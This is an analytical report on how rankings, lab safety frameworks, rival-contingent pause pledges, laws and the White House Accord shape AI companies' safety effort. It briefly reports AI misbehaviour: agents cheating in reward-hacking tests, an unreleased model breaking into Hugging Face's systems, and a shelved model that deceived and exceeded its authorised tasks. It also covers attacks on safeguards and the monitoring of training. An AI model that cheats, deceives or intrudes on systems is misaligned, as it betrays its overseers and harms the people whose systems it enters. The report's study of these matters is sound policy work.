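Three of the seven companies answered the institute's survey for the July 2025 edition: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in December. The institute's press release, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called this "a win for transparency". In 2026 Meta answered as well, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond either. DeepSeek has not answered in any of the three editions that included it.

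Meta rose to fourth place in the edition in which it started answering the questions, and xAI fell to seventh in the one in which it stopped. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If an expert weighted all ten equally, it could add at most about 0.07 to the overall score, far less than either company's change. But the answers also help with other indicators, since almost half of the questions concern whistleblowing policies, which companies often keep private. Still, in July 2025 Zhipu got an F despite answering, and Anthropic came first without doing so.

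If a company refuses to help the raters, the institute still grades it from public evidence, so the company cannot withdraw from the Index as hospitals withdrew from Medicare's bonus scheme. This keeps the worst performers in the ranking, though it makes their scores less reliable.

### What labs changed after their grades

The companies' clearest response to the Index was to answer its survey. The evidence that they changed their safety practices in response is weaker, and the strongest example concerns whistleblowing. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after press reports about restrictive terms for its staff. The institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same.

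According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic had by December shared more details of its policy and promised to publish it soon. It had published the policy by July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had revealed only parts of their arrangements, and xAI had published no policy.

The order of events fits a public comparison having prompted Anthropic to act, but does not prove it. Anthropic may have planned to publish anyway, and state laws also gave companies reasons to review their policies. Even if the Index was responsible, the company that responded most fully was already ranked first.

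Other advice had less effect. In July 2025 the institute told Zhipu to publish the safety framework it had promised at an international summit in Seoul, and told DeepSeek to develop one. A year later, neither had published one. xAI did publish a framework, but the experts found that it didn't connect breaches of its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

Expensive safety work may have declined. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants to measure how much a model could help someone cause biological harm. In the 2026 edition, no company had run such a trial on the flagship model under review. Publishing a policy costs far less than running a trial. Companies in other industries also responded to ratings mainly with easy changes, such as sustainability reports.

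### A ranking with a minimum standard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched a narrower ranking and a fixed standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The researchers estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get past each model's safeguards and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attack in the tests, while those from xAI and Google did not.

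FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists the kinds of attack that any frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI based it entirely on defences that some developers already use, which makes it similar to Japan's Top Runner targets. A lab far behind the leaders would be unlikely to top the ranking soon, but it could reach the minimum with methods that already work at other labs.

FAR.AI bases its standard on what other labs have shown to be practical, which avoids the difficult question of how much protection is enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. But if every lab's defences are weak, FAR.AI's standard will be weak too. FAR.AI accepts this limit and says that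 passing does not certify a model as secure.

A minimum standard matters especially for misuse because an attacker can choose among models. Suppose the safeguards at two labs each take 100 units of effort to defeat, and those at two other labs each take 1. If a prize for first place leads one of the stronger labs to reach 200, the attacker still needs only 1 unit, and the same is true if only one of the weaker labs improves. If a standard requires every lab to reach at least 50, the easiest attack takes 50 times as much effort. A prize for first place therefore does little to prevent misuse, although it may produce better defences that other labs can copy later.

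FAR.AI's leaderboard and standard together resemble a rule that combines a ranking with a fixed threshold, but neither carries a reward beyond publicity. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts, which would give labs a financial reason to meet it. The launch results cover four models at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the leaderboard or the standard has made any lab improve its safeguards.

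### New trackers in December 2026

Two more trackers appeared on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index scores both because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Artificial Analysis wants the index to help customers choose a model, so labs' rewards are likely to depend on rank.

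Four of the index's five tests are public, which makes it easier for labs to train their models to pass them. For now, the index leaves out deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so labs might move effort away from both if customers relied on it heavily. The index's risk categories come from a partnership with Nvidia and Microsoft, which also develop models and so have an interest in what counts as safe.

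The other tracker, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers 17 tests, including tests for sycophancy and for reward hacking, which is when an AI agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reported the results as a ranking, and the seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

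However, two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. A company's place in such a ranking can therefore depend on which of its models the rater picks. Google released both models before the tracker existed, so the tracker cannot have caused the difference.

Older projects include the nonprofit SaferAI's ranking of labs' safety frameworks and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. With several rankings available, labs can choose which result to advertise, as business schools do. For example, Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index, while OpenAI leads Gray Swan's test of cheating. But both labs are near the top of the AI Safety Index, FAR.AI's ranking and the cheating test, which measure quite different things. This makes it more likely that their lead over the other labs reflects a real difference and not just one rater's choices.

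### The "race to the top" and its critics

Amodei argues that competition can spread responsible practices across the industry in a race to the top. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, has similarly promoted the Index as a way to drive a "race to the top". When the institute launched the first edition, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the Index's experts, said it could encourage competitors to act more responsibly.

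Labs have copied some safety practices from each other. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's ranking had published safety frameworks, and Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing a whistleblowing policy. Critics say the copying has not slowed the capability race. Huo (2026) reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that researchers thought the leading companies were too focused on racing and that safety was falling behind. Stuart Russell, who has served on all four panels, said in the institute's summary of the 2026 edition that the capabilities race had "become more extreme".

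Competition can also lead labs to weaken their safety commitments, since rivals that copy the safety leader's practices may also copy its decision to abandon them. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, in some cases making them depend on what rivals do. One of the Index's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A fixed legal standard would not fall when the leader weakened its commitments, though governments can weaken standards too.

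Another of the Index's experts warned of "safety-washing", meaning companies presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The grades lend some support to this, since no company has scored above a C+ overall, and the best grade for existential safety in July 2026 was a D+. A lab can rank first with a grade like that, and customers who see only its rank may think it safer than it is. Tegmark concluded in 2025 that self-regulation was not working and called for legally binding safety standards like those for medicine, food and aircraft.

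The disagreement is partly about what kinds of safety effort can come from competition. Publishing a whistleblowing policy hardly slows a lab down, so even a small gain in reputation may justify it. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 is a harder test of whether competition works, because a rival that copied it would lose time in the capability race. The latest edition of the Index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect the delay.

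## Fixed thresholds in lab policies and in law

Most leading labs publish a safety framework, a set of fixed thresholds that the lab imposes on itself. Each threshold usually describes a dangerous capability. Once a model has that capability, the lab must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or, at the highest levels, develops it further. Crossing the threshold earns the lab nothing, but safety effort lets it continue, with less delay if it prepared the safeguards early.

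The lab also writes the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it, and can change it later. Lawmakers have so far limited that freedom only slightly.

### From a dangerous capability to a required safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model is High in biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework then requires safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must "halt further development"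 until it has specified them.

A group of senior staff at OpenAI recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership can reject the advice. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove that power.

Capability thresholds apply first to the lab with the most capable models. A lab a year behind may reach the same threshold a year later, when it can copy safeguards that already work elsewhere. This helps the lagging lab but gives it little reason to prepare before its own models become dangerous.

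A lab close to a threshold has an incentive to decide that it has not crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work.

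Anthropic has since redefined that threshold more than once. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold is crossed if a model replaces all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. It would not count as crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

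### Which promises depend on rivals

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the earlier policy as including a commitment to pause. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

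It replaced the old promise with three competitor-contingent pledges. Two of them cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- **If Anthropic is clearly in the lead**, it will delay such a model until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The pledge lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
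- **If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards**, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can.
- **If a rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost**, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

OpenAI's framework contains a different kind of condition. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer, but that would require few safeguards if the other developer had almost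 none.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's adoption of the full set of measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, required the company to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. On a plain reading, a model does not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if a rival's model can enable it too. Both companies have since updated their frameworks.

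| Promise | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: keep at least its present safeguards against help with known chemical and biological weapons | No |
| Anthropic: publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | No |
| Anthropic: delay a highly capable model until the risk is contained | Yes, Anthropic must be clearly ahead |
| Anthropic: delay such a model until it is as safe as rivals' models | Yes, all rivals with such models must have strong safeguards |
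| Anthropic: try to match a rival's better safeguard | Yes, a rival must have it |
| OpenAI: require safeguards at High and Critical | Yes, it may relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025): adopt the framework's measures | Yes, it may depend on others doing so |
| Meta (February 2025): stop a model that uniquely enables a catastrophe | Partly, through the word "uniquely" |

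Anthropic's pledges leave a large gap because they don't commit it to delay when it is level with its rivals and even one of them has weak safeguards. This is the most likely situation, since Amodei puts the leading US labs only a few months apart. If Anthropic had four rivals with highly capable models, and each independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, all four would have them only 41% of the time. Even then, the pledge to delay would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence of those safeguards.

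Anthropic's pledge for when it is the clear leader resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a lab with a large lead can be safe and still win the race. In its policy, Anthropic promises to use part of any lead for safety rather than all of it to get further ahead.

### The labs' reasons for not pausing alone

The Future of Life Institute found in summer 2026 that all four of these labs had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But Anthropic's own policy confirms the finding about Anthropic.

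Anthropic says it changed the policy because the public faces the combined risk from all labs. If one lab paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it made the change.

The argument depends on how rivals respond to a pause. If they carry on as before, a pause reduces only the risk from the paused lab's own AI models. But in Gan's main example and the noisy version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals become somewhat more cautious too. These models leave out the influence over customers, recruits and governments that a careful lab might lose if it fell far behind.

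Critics care more about how the change affects trust. A promise to stop matters most when a lab has the most to lose by stopping, and if the lab withdraws the promise as that moment approaches, rivals have less reason to believe its next promise. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited it with admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking the commitments later.

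The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse in private. If it goes ahead with a model largely because other labs' models are just as dangerous, its board and the trust that helps govern the company must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge publicly when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each proposal would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on identical, verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to pause first or defined what would start or end the pause.

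### Why a conditional pledge has two stable outcomes

Suppose two labs each choose a policy for the next ten quarters. A lab can pledge to keep strict safeguards until it learns that its rival has none, and then drop its own, or it can ignore the safeguards from the start. In each quarter, a lab earns 10 if both have safeguards and 5 if neither does. If only one has them, that lab earns 2 and its rival earns 12.

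Without the pledge, each lab would do better in any one quarter by dropping its safeguards, whatever its rival did, because 12 is more than 10 and 5 is more than 2. The pledge changes this by making the gain temporary. If a lab notices after one quarter that its rival has no safeguards, the totals over ten quarters are:

| | Lab B pledges | Lab B ignores the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pledges** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 47, B earns 57 |
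| **Lab A ignores the safeguards** | A earns 57, B earns 47 | A earns 50, B earns 50 |

If B complies with the safeguards, A gets 100 by complying too and 57 by ignoring them. If B ignores them, A gets 50 by ignoring them too and 47 by complying. The labs can therefore settle into either both complying or both ignoring the safeguards. Both are worse off when neither complies, but a lab that starts complying alone loses 3. This may explain why labs that say they would welcome a joint pause do not offer to pause first.

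The outcome depends on what the labs expect of each other. With these numbers, pledging is the better choice if a lab thinks its rival is at least 7% likely to pledge too. If a lab needs six quarters to notice a breach, that minimum rises to 69%. If noticing takes eight quarters, a lab that ignores the safeguards earns 106 against a rival that pledges, so only the bad outcome is stable.

Anthropic's pledge to match its rivals' safety requires "strong evidence" about their safeguards, so it is only as useful as the information labs have about each other. A government could also remove the bad outcome by fining any lab without safeguards more than 3 a quarter. Each lab would then do better with safeguards even if it expected its rival to have none. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would have third parties decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether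 the arguments are good enough.

### Cases in which a standard delayed a model

In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that it might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company also paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold.

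OpenAI also introduced monitoring that checks every token (a short piece of text) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It made this monitoring compulsory for a major stage of training on its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a training run needs, which is a large and measurable increase in safety effort.

The same episode exposed a weakness in capability thresholds, which is that a threshold fails to protect people if the lab misjudges whether a model has crossed it. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running the monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

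OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. That would be stricter than a rule that applies only above a capability threshold. But OpenAI was still working on the rules, and it described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as an aspiration.

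The clearest case of a lab giving up a planned release because a model failed the lab's own safety standard is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

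Anthropic's decisions of November 2026 are harder to classify. Amodei announced the six-week training delay without citing a threshold that a model had crossed, and said that no incident had prompted it. The pledge that applies to a clear leader probably did not require the delay either, since the leading US labs were so close. Anthropic had noted in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it seems to have done so here. Its pause on general releases of new frontier models is closer to a fixed standard, because it lasts until the company's filters against misuse improve.

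Nine months after it gave up its promise to pause even if other labs did not, Anthropic delayed training. A lab may therefore stop without a binding pledge, and OpenAI's record shows that a lab with a framework can still miss a danger. Outsiders should judge frameworks partly by what labs do when a delay is expensive.

The motives are much less clear than the decisions. OpenAI had lost a planned release, which suggests that its standard constrained it. But it also had strong commercial and political reasons to look careful after its models had broken into outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was delaying the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal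 safety warnings months before the break-ins.

Concern about safety, fear of another incident and a wish to avoid regulation would all have favoured shelving the model, so it is impossible to tell from the decision which mattered most. Anthropic's motives are also hard to separate, because it uses its reputation for caution to attract customers and recruits. For a regulator, the motive matters mainly because it affects whether the restraint will last. A lab that delays a model to repair its reputation may stop once the public loses interest.

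### What the laws require

US state laws mostly require labs to publish a safety plan and follow it, rather than to achieve a safe outcome. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, both of which take effect in January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls the Illinois law the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

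The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to set criteria for acceptable risk and to go ahead with a model only if the model meets them.

| Rule | Main requirement | Who sets the level of safety |
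|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The lab |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a framework; report such incidents within 72 hours | The lab |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The lab |
| EU Code of Practice (for developers that sign) | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The lab proposes it, and the EU's AI Office can challenge it |

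The European rule comes closest to requiring an outcome, but each lab still begins by deciding what counts as acceptable. None of the four sets a common pass mark, such as a share of attacks that every model must withstand.

A law that requires labs only to keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A lab could break the law by continuing past a threshold at which it had pledged to pause, but not if it had pledged only to "consider" pausing. Auditors can catch a lab that breaks its plan, but they can't make it strengthen a weak one. The state laws therefore make existing commitments more reliable but may discourage ambitious new ones.

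Labs can also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. Where SB 53 and other legal requirements differ from Anthropic's own policy, Anthropic addresses them in separate documents. OpenAI also keeps its *Frontier Governance Framework* separate from its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently. It may therefore be unclear whether breaking a voluntary commitment also breaks the law.

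The penalties in the state laws are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. In Gan's model, it could take thousands of times that amount to get a large lab to accept a one-month delay. A lab might publish a document on time to avoid a $1 million fine, but it would not postpone a major model for that reason alone. Under the AI Act, fines for these developers can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales. A lab that breaks a safety law could lose more from the damage to its reputation than from any of these fines.

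New York's requirements and California's full requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold spares small, lagging labs a burden that might drive them out of the market. It could also exempt a small lab with a dangerous model, since revenue is a poor measure of what a lab's models can do.

The EU Code combines its fixed rule with a standard that rises as the field advances. Signatories must adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework and run evaluations that are at least state of the art. When one lab develops a better test, the others may eventually have to use something as good, much as Japanese manufacturers had to catch up with the most efficient appliance. But the duty gives the leader less reason to publish a test that only it can afford, and running the best available tests doesn't ensure that a model is safe. Meta declined to sign the Code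 in July 2025, so it would have to show its compliance with the Act in another way.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six US companies signed on 29 September 2026, sets standards for how a lab checks its work. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it has four layers:

- **Controls inside the company** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into systems
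- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls
- **An independent committee of the company's board** that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

A lab far behind on safety could set up all four layers without overtaking a rival, so the Accord avoids the discouragement effect. But it does not specify how safe a model has to be, so a lab could have excellent auditors and still accept a large risk.

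The Accord places no new legal duty on its signatories. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord sets no penalties, as Gan notes, and no limit on how fast labs develop AI. The audits could still reduce risk by finding faults that a lab would otherwise miss.

Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text allows for the government to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. At those meetings they could agree on the shared pass mark that the state laws lack, although they would be setting it for themselves.

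The outside audits could also make competitor-contingent pledges easier to keep, because a lab needs to know whether its rivals are complying. But for now, the Accord directs each auditor's findings to the audited company's board. Unless the companies publish those findings or share them with each other, a lab will still have to guess what its rivals are doing.
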